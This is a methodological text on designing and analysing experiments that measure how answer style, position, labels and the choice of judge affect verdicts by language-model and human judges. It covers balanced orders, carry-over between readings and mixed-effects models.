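To measure style and position together, a researcher can show the judge both versions of each item in both orders, which takes four prompts per item. Suppose the two answers are equally good, being shown first multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 4, being shown second divides them by 4, and a style edit multiplies them by 2.25. The table shows how often the judge picks the answer the edit targets.

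| | Targeted answer first | Targeted answer second | Average of both orders | No position preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Edited version | 90% | 36% | 63% | 69% |
| Change | +10 | +16 | +13 | +19 |

The first two columns give three effects, in percentage points:

style effect = [(90 − 80) + (36 − 20)] / 2 = 13

position effect = [(80 − 20) + (90 − 36)] / 2 = 57

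interaction = (90 − 80) − (36 − 20) = −6

The interaction means that the edit adds 6 points less when the targeted answer comes first. In this example, that happens only because an answer already winning 80% of the time has little room to gain. In log-odds, the edit has the same effect in both orders, so the interaction is zero. The log-odds interaction would not be zero if, for example, a confident tone swayed the judge only in the answer it read first.

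Averaging over both orders exactly removes the advantage an answer gets from its position, because each answer comes first once. The original version therefore wins 50% of the time against an equally good opponent, as it should. But the average only approximates how the judge would behave without a position preference. Such a judge would pick the edited answer 69% of the time, a style effect of 19 points, compared with 13 for the actual judge when the answers are in random order. The actual effect is smaller because position decides many verdicts that style could otherwise have changed. Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages recovers the 69% exactly if the model is correct.

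If a study doesn't balance the order of the answers, an effect of position can look like an effect of style. Suppose a researcher puts the targeted answer second in the original prompt and first in the edited one. The share of verdicts favoring that answer rises from 20% to 90%, an apparent style effect of 70 points, of which 57 are due to position. With the positions reversed, the share falls from 80% to 36%, so an edit that helps the answer seems to lower its share by 44 points. Soumik's original comparisons had a similar problem, because the markdown version always came first.

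Using the same order for both versions of an item avoids this confusion, but the result still depends on the order. It is 10 points if the targeted answer comes first and 16 if it comes second. If a judge always picked the first answer, no edit would have any effect in either order, even if style would otherwise affect its verdicts.

For each item, the researcher subtracts the original verdict from the edited one in each order and averages the two differences. The mean of these averages over all items is the net shift. If four prompts per item are too expensive, the researcher can randomly assign half of the items to each order and use the same order for both versions of an item.

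### Discarding verdicts that disagree

When the two orders produce different winners, many researchers discard the pair or call it a tie. Li and colleagues note that this makes the results more consistent but can lose information. The choice between discarding the pair and calling it a tie matters a great deal in a study of style.

Calling the pair a tie is harmless if a tie counts as half a win, because an answer that wins in one order and loses in the other then scores ½, its average over both orders. Discarding the pair changes what the study estimates, because most of the discarded pairs are close calls. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites an earlier test of the decision model Jev, in which reversing the order changed 46% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 but only 3 of the 1,293 with a probability of at least 0.9.

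Suppose a study has 600 clear items, on which neither style nor order changes the verdict, and 400 close calls that behave as in the table above. The targeted answer is better in half of the clear items.

| Treatment of disagreements between orders | Items remaining | Estimated style effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average both orders, or count a tie as ½ | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| Discard an item if the orders disagree on either version | about 650 | 2.6 points |
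| Discard disagreements separately for each version | about 728 original, 755 edited | 6.9 points |

Discarding whole items halves the estimate, because the share of close calls falls from 40% to 8%. Discarding separately for the original and edited versions raises the estimate. Among the remaining close calls, the odds that the targeted answer won are the product of its odds in the two orders. Multiplying them cancels the position preference but squares the edit's effect on the odds, from a factor of 2.25 to about 5. The original and edited results also no longer cover the same items.

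The case for discarding pairs whose verdict flips is stronger when the goal is to find the right answer. Shaik and colleagues tested their four judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark with known correct answers. The verdict in the first order was correct on 60% to 69% of the pairs whose verdict stayed the same after the swap, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs whose verdict flipped. Discarding the flipped pairs therefore removes verdicts that are about as accurate as chance and leaves more reliable ones.

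Inconsistent verdicts also do little harm to a ranking of many texts, since it hardly changes when two neighbouring texts trade places. In Brocai and Becker's readability test, Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' rankings about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

But as Brocai and Becker point out, a judge could decide close pairs by an irrelevant feature such as length and still rank texts well. A study of style needs to detect this kind of bias. In a debate between equally capable AI systems, close calls may be common, and a debater that wins them through style has an advantage.

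### Position preference in newer judges

Newer language-model judges are much less sensitive to the order of the answers. In October 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reported an excess flip rate under a swap of 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for the five language models from 2026. The 95% intervals for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5, two of those five, extend up to 10 and 9 points, so a moderate effect remains possible for them.

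All eight decision models still showed the bias, with an excess of 8 to 24 verdicts per 100, although every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Five of them favoured the second answer, two favoured the first, and Perplexity Decider favoured neither overall. The study can't show whether the cause is the models' additional training, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation before the verdict.

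Users of a decision model can ask for a verdict with the answers in each order and average the two probabilities. This doubles the cost, but decision models are cheap to run. Averaging changed their accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only the largest gain, for Tev1 4B, was clearly different from zero.

The low rates for the newest language models come from one set of preference data and may not hold for other material. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared weaker and stronger judges on four datasets and found that the stronger ones had less position bias but still had some. A researcher who wants to use only one order should therefore first run a swap check on a sample of their own items.

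## Designs for human judges, who remember what they have read

A language model that starts each request with an empty context can judge both versions of an item in both orders, but a person can't, because they remember the first version when they judge the second. For example, someone who has just rejected the claim that fingernails grow after death will recognise it when it is presented again as "an indisputable fact". Statisticians call the first version's influence on the second verdict carry-over.

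Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, list three reasons to worry about asking people the same thing twice. The first question may draw people's attention to something they would otherwise have ignored, they may want to stay consistent with their earlier answer, and they may guess the purpose of the study and respond accordingly (a demand effect). A judge who notices that only the tone has changed can easily guess the purpose.

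### Waiting between the two versions

One remedy is a washout period, a gap long enough for judges to forget the first version. Radiologists need one when they read two kinds of image of the same patients. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 68 radiology experiments that memory could have biased. Researchers left a gap in 46 of them, with a median of 14 days. In earlier studies that the review cites, readers recognised images slightly more often than chance after up to a few days, and had no conscious memory of them after 50 days. Recognition of everyday images drops sharply in the first month, but people may still remember after a year what they remembered after a month. A debate with a plot is probably easier to remember than a scan, so 14 days may be too short for text.

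Researchers can also show half of the judges the original first and the other half the edited version first. This cancels any advantage of being read second that both versions share equally, such as the judge's familiarity with the question, but not the judge's wish to be consistent. Suppose an edit raises the share of verdicts for the targeted answer from 50% to 60% among judges who have seen only one version, and an earlier verdict pulls the later one 4 points towards it. The edited version then gets 56% when read second and the original gets 54%, so averaging over both orders gives an effect of 6 points instead of 10.

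| | Original | Edited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Second reading | 54% | 56% | 2 points |
| Average | 52% | 58% | 6 points |

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive the general result:

average of both readings = net shift + (c₀ − c₁) / 2

Here c₀ is the carry-over from the original to the edited version, and c₁ is the carry-over from the edited version to the original. In the example they are −4 and +4, so the estimate is 4 points too low, however many judges take part. Carry-over does not bias the estimate if it is the same in both directions.

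Testing for carry-over and ignoring it when the test finds nothing is unsafe, because the test is weak. In a survey experiment with 453 people that Liu and Zhang reanalysed, the first answers alone gave 80% power to detect an effect of 0.20 scale points, but the carry-over test reached that power only for a difference of 0.34. They recommend reporting how large c₀ − c₁ would have to be to make a significant result insignificant:

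smallest such difference = 2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|) × estimate

The t in the formula is the estimate divided by its standard error. For a shift of 8 points with a standard error of 2, the formula gives 8.2 points. Consistency makes a real shift look smaller, so it threatens a positive finding less than a demand effect does, since a demand effect can create one.

Asking people twice may do only modest damage to the estimate. Jordan and colleagues ran six political survey experiments with 13,163 American adults and found that it weakened the effects slightly but consistently. They still recommend it for most surveys because it makes estimates much more precise. In one experiment with 453 people, using both answers cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. But those survey questions take seconds to read, and people who have reasoned through a whole debate may hold on to their verdict more firmly.

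### Four lists for 40 items

The usual solution is to show each judge every item once and vary the version from judge to judge. Two styles and two orders give four versions of each item, so four lists are needed to cover every version of all 40 items. In the table, "first" and "second" give the position of the targeted answer.

| | Items 1–10 | Items 11–20 | Items 21–30 | Items 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
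| List 1 | Original, first | Original, second | Edited, first | Edited, second |
| List 2 | Original, second | Edited, first | Edited, second | Original, first |
| List 3 | Edited, first | Edited, second | Original, first | Original, second |
| List 4 | Edited, second | Original, first | Original, second | Edited, first |

If ten judges work through each list, the study collects 1,600 verdicts. Every item receives 20 verdicts on the original and 20 on the edited version, half of them in each order. Comparing the two sets gives the net shift for that item.

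When the shares are near 50%, the standard error is about 16 points for a single item and 2.5 points for the average of all 40. The smaller figure applies only to these 40 items and assumes that the edit affects all judges alike. A model that lets judges and items vary can remove both restrictions.

The two versions of an item go to different people, so an unusual group of judges can distort the result for that item. The average over items is safer because each judge sees 20 original and 20 edited items, so a general tendency to pick targeted answers adds equally to the results for both versions.

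People may need the balanced order less than machines do. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no preference for the first or second answer among human annotators (p = .593). But balancing takes no extra effort here, and it protects against a preference that appears only with other material.

Forty items are too many for one judge if each item is a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), a session took about 11 minutes, so judging all forty would take more than seven hours. Researchers can instead divide the items into ten sets of four and give each judge one set, so that the judge sees one item in each version. Each judge then works for about 45 minutes, and it takes 400 judges to collect the same 1,600 verdicts.

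Debate experiments have used quite different numbers of judges and items. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 verdicts on debates and 448 on conversations with a single AI adviser, using 68 judges and 121 claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for 100 pairs of statements and gave each person only one item, so that no debate could influence the verdict on another.

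Judges may become more skilled or more tired as they go on. Giving each judge a separate random order of items spreads these changes over both styles. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges decided which of two documents looked human-written. They picked the document from the control group 45.9% of the time in the first third of a session, 45.7% in the second and 46.0% in the last. This steady average doesn't rule out that tired judges rely more on style, so researchers should also compare the effect of the edit early and late in the session.

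The lists do not prevent demand effects either. A judge who reads forty answers, twenty of them angry, may well suspect that the study is about anger. Giving each judge only one style avoids this contrast, but differences between judges then no longer cancel, so the study needs more judges.

### Limits on the human flip rate

In the four-list design, no judge gives a verdict on both versions of an item, so nobody can count flips. As in the detective-story study, the shares of verdicts for the targeted answer only place limits on the flip rate.

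Calculating these limits for each item and then averaging them can narrow the range considerably. Suppose the targeted answer's share rises from 90% to 95% on half of the items and from 10% to 15% on the other half.

| | Original | Edited | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items with a strong targeted answer | 90% | 95% | 5% | 15% |
| Items with a weak targeted answer | 10% | 15% | 5% | 25% |
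| Average of the two limits | | | 5% | 20% |
| Limits from the overall shares | 50% | 55% | 5% | 95% |

The overall shares are consistent with almost any flip rate because they don't show that most judges agree on each item. But with only 20 verdicts per version, random error in the shares makes the range of possible flip rates look narrower than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping similar items and having a separate set of judges decide which are similar.

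Even if people could forget the first version, many of their changed verdicts would be due to chance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer as before in only 68% of cases. The figure was 59% when their first preference had been slight and 74% when it had been strong. The 2026 language models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* changed at most 9.3% of their verdicts on repeated preference items. This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different items and the human annotators could also answer "about the same".

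Human ratings can be fairly stable when a comparison is repeated. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated some pairs after a long delay with the answers in reverse order, and the ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

### Attention checks and exclusions

That study also included pairs of identical answers, which an attentive judge should recognise as the same. Another check is to tell participants to select a particular response. Researchers should fix the rules for excluding people in advance, as they do for excluding edits.

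Screening judges before they see any edited item changes whom the result describes, though it can't create a difference between the versions. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) asked participants which of two texts sounded more confident, and admitted only people who had agreed with the majority on at least four of five examples. The 129 participants therefore had a fairly typical sense of what confidence sounds like.

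Exclusions based on behaviour during the experiment are riskier, even when researchers set the rules in advance. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) preregistered their exclusion rules. Of 320 participants, they removed six who failed an attention check and ten who got fewer than half of the factual questions right. The AI's answers to those questions were always correct, so the second rule may have removed people who resisted the AI. Removing ten people can't have changed the results much, but a stricter rule might have.

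Reading time poses a similar problem. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, the fastest quarter of responses, all under 10.6 seconds, were close to guesses. Dropping responses below a fixed time would remove different kinds of judges from the two versions, because an edit that lengthens an answer also lengthens the reading time. Applying the cut-off to separate check items instead avoids this.

### Confidence ratings

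Human verdicts are expensive, so it makes sense to also ask judges how confident they are. A simple score is the judge's confidence from 0 to 100, made negative if the judge doesn't pick the targeted answer. If an edit changes no verdicts but lowers the average confidence of the judges who don't pick that answer from 90 to 60, their average score rises from −90 to −60.

Confidence ratings do give some indication of whether a verdict is correct. Among Carro and colleagues' judges, 61% of verdicts after a debate were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. But Rahman and colleagues found that people were overconfident, especially at ratings above 80, so a rating of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right.

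Wu and colleagues' experiment shows why changes in ratings and reversals of verdicts can differ. The 304 remaining participants each rated 24 factual claims or opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response to each and then rated it again. The slider had no midpoint, so every rating also counted as a verdict. The study used 240 statements, with responses in six versions that combined little or much detail with a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Each participant saw all six versions, on different statements. Detailed responses in a neutral tone were associated with the largest changes in ratings. A confident tone also moved ratings towards the AI's position, but it reversed fewer verdicts.

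The researchers collected a rating before and after each response, so they could count individual flips, and 21% of ratings switched to the AI's side. These flips measure the effect of reading a response, whatever its tone. Nobody saw the same statement in two tones, so the effect of tone has to be estimated by comparing different statements. The first rating remained visible on the slider, which may have encouraged people to stay close to it.

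Participants moved away from the AI's position in 19% of cases, often because they had misread which side it was on. This was more common when the AI sounded unsure. Hedging can therefore change a verdict by making an answer harder to understand. A short comprehension question, which Wu and colleagues included, can detect this.

### Labels, tone and citations

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) reports the most closely matched human and machine experiments. Haverals and Martin changed the labels on texts but not the texts themselves. They used 30 pairs of short stories, each pair written in a particular style, with one version by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4. Each of 556 people chose the better example of the style in five pairs, and was randomly assigned to see no labels, correct labels or swapped labels throughout. Thirteen language models did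 the same task.

| Share choosing GPT-4's text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus correct | +13.7 points | +34.3 points |

People and models both favoured whichever text was labelled as written by a human, and the models did so far more strongly. The interval for the effect on people is about 9 to 18 points if all 2,780 verdicts are treated as independent, but this is probably too narrow because each person gave five verdicts. The label also named Queneau, so some people may have responded to a famous author rather than to human authorship. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, using only models as judges, and found a similar effect.

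The human shares are compatible with a flip rate anywhere from 13.7% to 90.7%. A second experiment measured the flip rate directly for 14 models by having each judge the same pairs under both sets of labels. The models reversed 32.5% of 5,846 choices, and the net shift was 25.8 points. About 29% of choices therefore moved towards the text newly labelled as human and only 3% away from it, so chance can explain few of the reversals.

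Results for a single item can differ considerably from the average. One exercise banned the letter "e", which GPT-4 used nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, but only 6 of 33 did when they thought a human had written it. The flip rate for this item is therefore between 21% and 57%, before allowing for sampling error. With so few verdicts, the drop itself could be due to chance.

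Tone has smaller and less certain effects. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people a single AI explanation of a moral judgment, written in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. The explanations were drawn from 400 scenarios. Of those who read the neutral version, 47.0% reported an error in the reasoning, compared with 40.5% of those who read the confident version. Agreement with the judgment and trust in the AI hardly changed.

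Comparing those two rates without adjustment gives an interval of roughly −15 to +2 points, although the drop was significant in a model that accounted for the scenario and the type of error. The rates also appear to include people whose explanation had no error, so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms. The effect sizes can't be compared with those from tests of confident wording on machine judges, because machine judges usually choose between two answers, while these people searched one explanation for mistakes.

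Citations seem to affect people and machines in opposite ways, but the two studies' designs differ too much to be sure. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate each answer. They randomly assigned each person to receive answers with zero, one or five citations, and any citations were either relevant or taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were irrelevant, though relevant ones raised it more. Decision models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* typically avoided an answer with an invented citation. But those models compared two answers and were given the full reference, while the human participants rated one answer at a time and saw only a number unless they moved the mouse over it. The participants checked the citations on fewer than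 10% of the answers that had any.

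## Mixed-effects models across items and judges

A few judges can produce thousands of verdicts on a few dozen items, and counting each verdict as independent evidence makes the interval for the edit's average effect too narrow. Resampling whole items, as in the paired studies, accounts for differences between items in how much the edit shifts verdicts, but not for differences between judges. A mixed-effects model estimates both kinds of variation and widens the interval accordingly.

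*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked twelve language models yes-or-no questions about 63 items, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each model judged each item with no earlier conversation, and again after a conversation in which the answers had been mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split. The same statistics apply when the change is a style edit instead of an earlier conversation. Averaging over repeated runs left 8,387 differences between a model's answers with and without the conversation, or about 133 per item.

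Items accounted for 6.6% of the variance in these differences, a share known as the intraclass correlation. The design effect shows how much information the overlap costs:

design effect = 1 + (differences per item − 1) × intraclass correlation = 1 + 132 × 0.066 = 9.7

Temkit estimates the effective sample size at about 870, which is 8,387 differences divided by a design effect of 9.7. When each item contributes 133 differences, even a weak correlation among them removes about 90% of the apparent evidence. The sample size estimate is rough, because resampling whole items widened the overall interval about twofold, whereas that design effect implies threefold.

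The correction changes one of Temkit's results. For questions about forum comments, a test that treats all differences as independent gives a p-value below one in ten million, but the interval from resampled items is −0.23 to 0.01 standard deviations, which includes zero. Only 21 of the 63 items were forum comments, and the effect depended heavily on which comments were used.

### Building the model one term at a time

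Let x be 0 for the original version of an item and 1 for the edited one. The simplest logistic model of the verdict is

log-odds of picking the targeted answer = α + δx

Here α is the baseline and δ is the effect of the edit. If α = 0 and δ = 0.4, the edit raises the probability of picking the targeted answer from 50% to 60%. Statisticians call δ a fixed effect because the model gives it one value for all items and judges.

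Random intercepts let the baseline vary:

log-odds = α + uᵢ + vⱼ + δx

The term uᵢ is high for an item whose targeted answer is strong, and vⱼ is high for a judge that tends to pick targeted answers. The model assumes that uᵢ is normally distributed around zero and estimates its standard deviation, and it does the same for vⱼ. It also pulls the estimate for an item with few verdicts towards the average, because a few verdicts are weak evidence that the item is unusual.

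This version still assumes that the edit moves every item and every judge by the same δ. In a paired study, differences in baseline largely cancel anyway, so random intercepts alone do little to correct the interval for the edit's effect. The interval has to reflect differences in the effect itself, which random slopes describe:

log-odds = α + uᵢ + vⱼ + (δ + sᵢ + tⱼ)x

Here sᵢ is the extra effect of the edit on item i, and tⱼ is its extra effect on judge j. If the average effect δ is 0.4 and the judges' slopes have a standard deviation of 0.4, the edit moves the average judge towards the targeted answer but moves about one judge in six away from it. A further slope, wᵢⱼ, can allow for a judge that reacts unusually to a particular item.

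Software often labels a term an intercept when it acts as a slope. Temkit analysed differences between two conditions, so an item's intercept in that analysis shows how much more or less than average the conversation affected that item. Readers therefore need to check what the outcome is before judging whether a model has the right terms.

The data must also contain each answer in more than one style, which paired edits provide. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) warns that a model with a free effect for every unit can't estimate the effect of a feature that never varies within a unit. If every answer came in only one style, the model couldn't separate the effect of a confident style from the effect of the answer's quality.

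### What more items, judges and runs each reduce

A simple formula shows where the uncertainty in the average effect comes from. It uses percentage points instead of log-odds, so it is an approximation. Suppose that m judges each see n items in both versions, with R runs per version. For item i and judge j, the observed change in the share of verdicts for the targeted answer is

dᵢⱼ = δ + sᵢ + tⱼ + wᵢⱼ + (run error after the edit − run error before it)

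Averaging over everything leaves δ plus the averages of the other terms. There are n values of sᵢ, so the variance of their average is the item-slope variance divided by n, however many judges see each item. Likewise, m judges supply only m values of tⱼ. There are nm values of wᵢⱼ. Each run error is an average of R runs, and there is one for each version, hence the 2 in the last term:

variance of the average effect = item-slope variance/n + judge-slope variance/m + item-by-judge variance/(nm) + 2 × run variance/(nmR)

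A verdict that favours the targeted answer with probability p has a run variance of p(1 − p). The chance flip rate is therefore twice the average run variance.

The earlier study of 500 items and one judge had a flip rate of 12%, a chance flip rate of 8% and a net shift of 4 points, which puts the variance of the edit's true effect between items at about 0.038. Data from one judge can't show how much of this variance other judges would share. Suppose 0.020 is shared, 0.018 is specific to the combination of item and judge, and the effect varies between judges with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table gives each term in squared percentage points.

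| Design | Items | Judges | Item-by-judge | Runs | Total | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 5 judges, 1 run | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 9.0 | ±5.9 points |
| Ten times the runs | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.5 | ±5.4 points |
| Ten times the items | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.4 | ±4.6 points |
| Ten times the judges | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | ±3.2 points |

The first design takes 1,000 requests, and each of the others takes 10,000. Extra runs again do little, because they reduce only the last term. Extra items leave the judge term at 5.0, which then makes up over 90% of the total. Which addition helps most depends on the variances. Researchers can estimate these in a pilot and put them into the same formula when planning a study.

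Applying the formula to Temkit's data shows that the effective sample size of 870 allows for differences between items but not between models. The 12 models accounted for 2.6% of the variance and the 63 items for 6.6%. But 2.6% divided by 12 is about twice as large as 6.6% divided by 63, so the choice of models adds more uncertainty to the average than the choice of items. Allowing for both reduces the effective sample size to roughly 300 for a claim about language models in general, while 870 applies to a claim about these twelve.

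### Four documents and 10,944 marks

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) is an example of a study with many runs and very few items. Popov asked three language models to rate the writing in four of his own texts from 0 to 10. The filename attributed each text to nobody, to a person called Sergey or Chen, or to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The text never changed, so the filename is a cue rather than a style edit. Each model rated each text under each filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 ratings.

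The standard errors are small. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored texts labelled as Claude's 0.10 points lower than texts labelled as a rival's, with a standard error of 0.02. But the effect varied a lot between texts, as the first row of the table shows. The second row gives Gemini 4 Argon's response to an AI label compared with no label or Sergey's name.

| | Assignment | Book | Chess | Cournot | Average | Interval for these four texts | Interval if the texts are a sample |
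|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet: own label minus rivals' | −0.09 | −0.56 | −0.49 | +0.75 | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.06 | −1.1 to 0.9 |
| Argon: AI label minus none or Sergey | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.22 to −0.18 | −0.39 to −0.02 |

The last column treats each text's effect as one observation, so it has only four observations. For Sonnet, the interval becomes about 25 times as wide and is nearly useless for predicting how the model would treat a fifth text. More runs would barely narrow it, because run-to-run variation contributes less than 1% of the variance in that column. For Argon, the effect had the same direction on all four texts, and the wider interval still just excludes zero.

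The small standard errors mean we know precisely how much these labels changed the average mark of these four texts, and that filenames can affect these models' marks. They don't show that Sonnet marks down its own label on documents in general. Popov fitted a separate baseline for each text, which removes differences in the texts' quality but not differences in how the label affects each text, and notes that four documents were too few for clustered standard errors.

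The second study had far more texts and fewer runs. Each of the three models' families wrote one text for each of 30 briefs, such as an essay on coffee or a report on sleep. The same three judges rated each of the 90 texts twelve times under each of eight filenames. Texts from the same brief share a topic, so Popov first averaged each effect within each brief and then tested the 30 averages.

On these texts, all three judges gave lower marks under an AI label than under a human name, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. The marks were lower in all 30 briefs for GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon, and in 26 for Sonnet. In contrast, estimates from the first study imply that Sonnet's average mark was about 0.03 points higher under an AI label. The change might come from the larger number of texts or from their having been written by AI models.

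Popov also calculated the share of the variance in label effects that was persistent, meaning the same for every text. The rest is the random slope for texts. The table gives the persistent share, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Judge | Four human-written texts | 90 AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% (51 to 95) | 64% (59 to 70) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% (10 to 88) | 18% (13 to 26) |
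| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% (53 to 92) | 63% (58 to 69) |

The estimates hardly changed, but the first study's interval for Sonnet was almost uninformative. Popov's preregistered calculation gave Sonnet a share of −7.5% in that study. An estimate from four texts can be negative even though the true share can't.

For Sonnet, more than 80% of the label-related variance depended on the text, so its average penalty for AI labels is a poor predictor of how it will react to a particular document. The average is a better predictor for the other two judges.

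### Judges that react differently

Ignoring differences between judges can produce the same false precision. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own work when they don't know whose it is. Ten models each assembled 30 sets of story elements from a common pool, then all ten rated all 300 sets three times on a scale from 1 to 7. The sets consisted of ready-made sentences, so writing style could not reveal which model had assembled them.

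A model with random intercepts for judges, sets, and the models that made the sets estimated self-preference at 0.18 points, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.23. When the researchers added a random slope that let self-preference differ between judges, the estimate stayed at 0.18, but the interval widened to −0.08 to 0.44 and the p-value rose from below .001 to .17.

The judge term of the variance formula explains nearly all of the widening. The judges' slopes had a standard deviation of 0.41, and dividing by the square root of ten, the number of judges, gives a standard error of 0.13. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.25 and an interval from −0.07 to 0.43. The 9,000 ratings come from only ten judges, which limits how much they can show about judges in general.

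Much of the apparent self-preference came from two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which put at least 81% of their marks on two adjacent points of the scale. Without them, the estimate from the simpler model fell to zero. The model adjusts for the quality of each set as marked by all judges, so a judge that gives every set about the same mark will seem to favour its own sets if the other judges give them low marks. This probably happened here.

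In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a set was their own selection or another language model's, regardless of who had made it. The label "own" raised marks by an average of 0.43 points. This time the statistical model had only random intercepts, but we can check the effect using the published results for each judge. It was positive for all ten judges and ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. A t-test on those ten numbers gives an interval from about 0.31 to 0.55, so the evidence for this effect, unlike that for self-preference in the first experiment, remains strong when the judges are treated as a sample from a wider population.

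### A fixed panel or a sample of judges

The judge term belongs in the formula only if the study is meant to generalize to judges it didn't test. A company that always uses the same five models can treat them as a fixed panel. It wants to know how far an edit shifts those five models' verdicts on average, and testing all of them leaves no uncertainty from the choice of judges.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, work out the case in between, where a study uses K judges from a fixed panel of K_total. They model each judge's leniency as a constant offset, and these offsets add up to zero over the panel. If σ² is the variance of the offsets, then

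variance due to the choice of judges = (σ²/K) × (K_total − K)/(K_total − 1)

When their five judges scored GPT-5.2's answers on MT-Bench from 1 to 10, σ² was 0.34. Using one judge chosen at random gives a variance of 0.34, two give 0.13, and all five give zero. If the five were instead a sample of all possible judges, the variance with all five would still be about 0.08, or a standard error of 0.29 points.

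Rotating the panel, so that each judge scores every fifth answer, uses all the judges with the fewest calls. Zhu and colleagues compared this with using a single judge, at five judge calls per question. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of their simulations with the single judge and 20% with rotation.

A style study can also rotate judges if the same judge sees both versions of an item. The judge's leniency then cancels within the pair, and the rotation balances the judges' different reactions to the edit. With the variances used above, 100 items seen by all five judges give a margin of ±3.9 points for a fixed panel. Spreading the same 1,000 requests over 500 items, with one judge each, gives ±3.0. Rotation doesn't remove a judge's unusual reactions to particular items. Zhu and colleagues leave these in the residual variation.

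A result for a fixed panel can change if the panel has different judges. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families judge one another's answers and found that every family favoured its own, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced between the families.

A panel of judges may change even if the model names stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how severely different versions of the same models marked essays. Severity changed in all five comparisons, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000, and a provider restricted access to one judge during the study. A measured effect of style might also shift after an update, so a fixed panel should consist of specific model versions.

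Treating judges as a random sample is hard to justify, because nobody draws language models at random from a population. Of the eight decision models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, at least five come from the Qwen family. If related models react alike, these eight judges provide less information than eight independent ones would, and the formula's m is too large. A random slope for model family can help when a study includes enough families.

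### Few judges and models that fail to fit

A standard deviation estimated from a handful of judges is very uncertain. If the slopes are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five judges, and 0.5 to 6.3 times with three. Even with ten judges, the 0.41 that Chae and colleagues report is compatible with a true value between 0.28 and 0.75. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small with so few judges. When the judge term dominates, the multiplier for five judges should be about 2.8, which would widen the first margin in the design table from ±5.9 to over ±8 points.

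Prompt wording poses the same problem. A study usually uses only one phrasing of its instruction to the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) proposes using several phrasings to estimate how much the result depends on the wording, but finds that three are too few for a precise estimate.

With few judges, it is usually better to treat them as fixed effects, report the effect of style for each one separately, and treat only the items as random. The conclusions then apply only to the judges tested, but the data can support them.

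Software fitting the model may also stop before finding the best values, or return a singular fit, in which it estimates a standard deviation as zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. A standard deviation of zero doesn't prove that all judges react alike, because the data may be too sparse to show their differences.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested whether the same edited prompts flip the verdicts of decision models and of the 2026 language models. Its logistic model gives each prompt one random effect for decision models and another for language models, and estimates the correlation between the two. Over eleven tests the correlation was 0.95, and prompts accounted for 38% of the remaining variation in flips for decision models and 42% for language models. In four of the eleven separate tests, however, the fit was singular, with a correlation of exactly 1.

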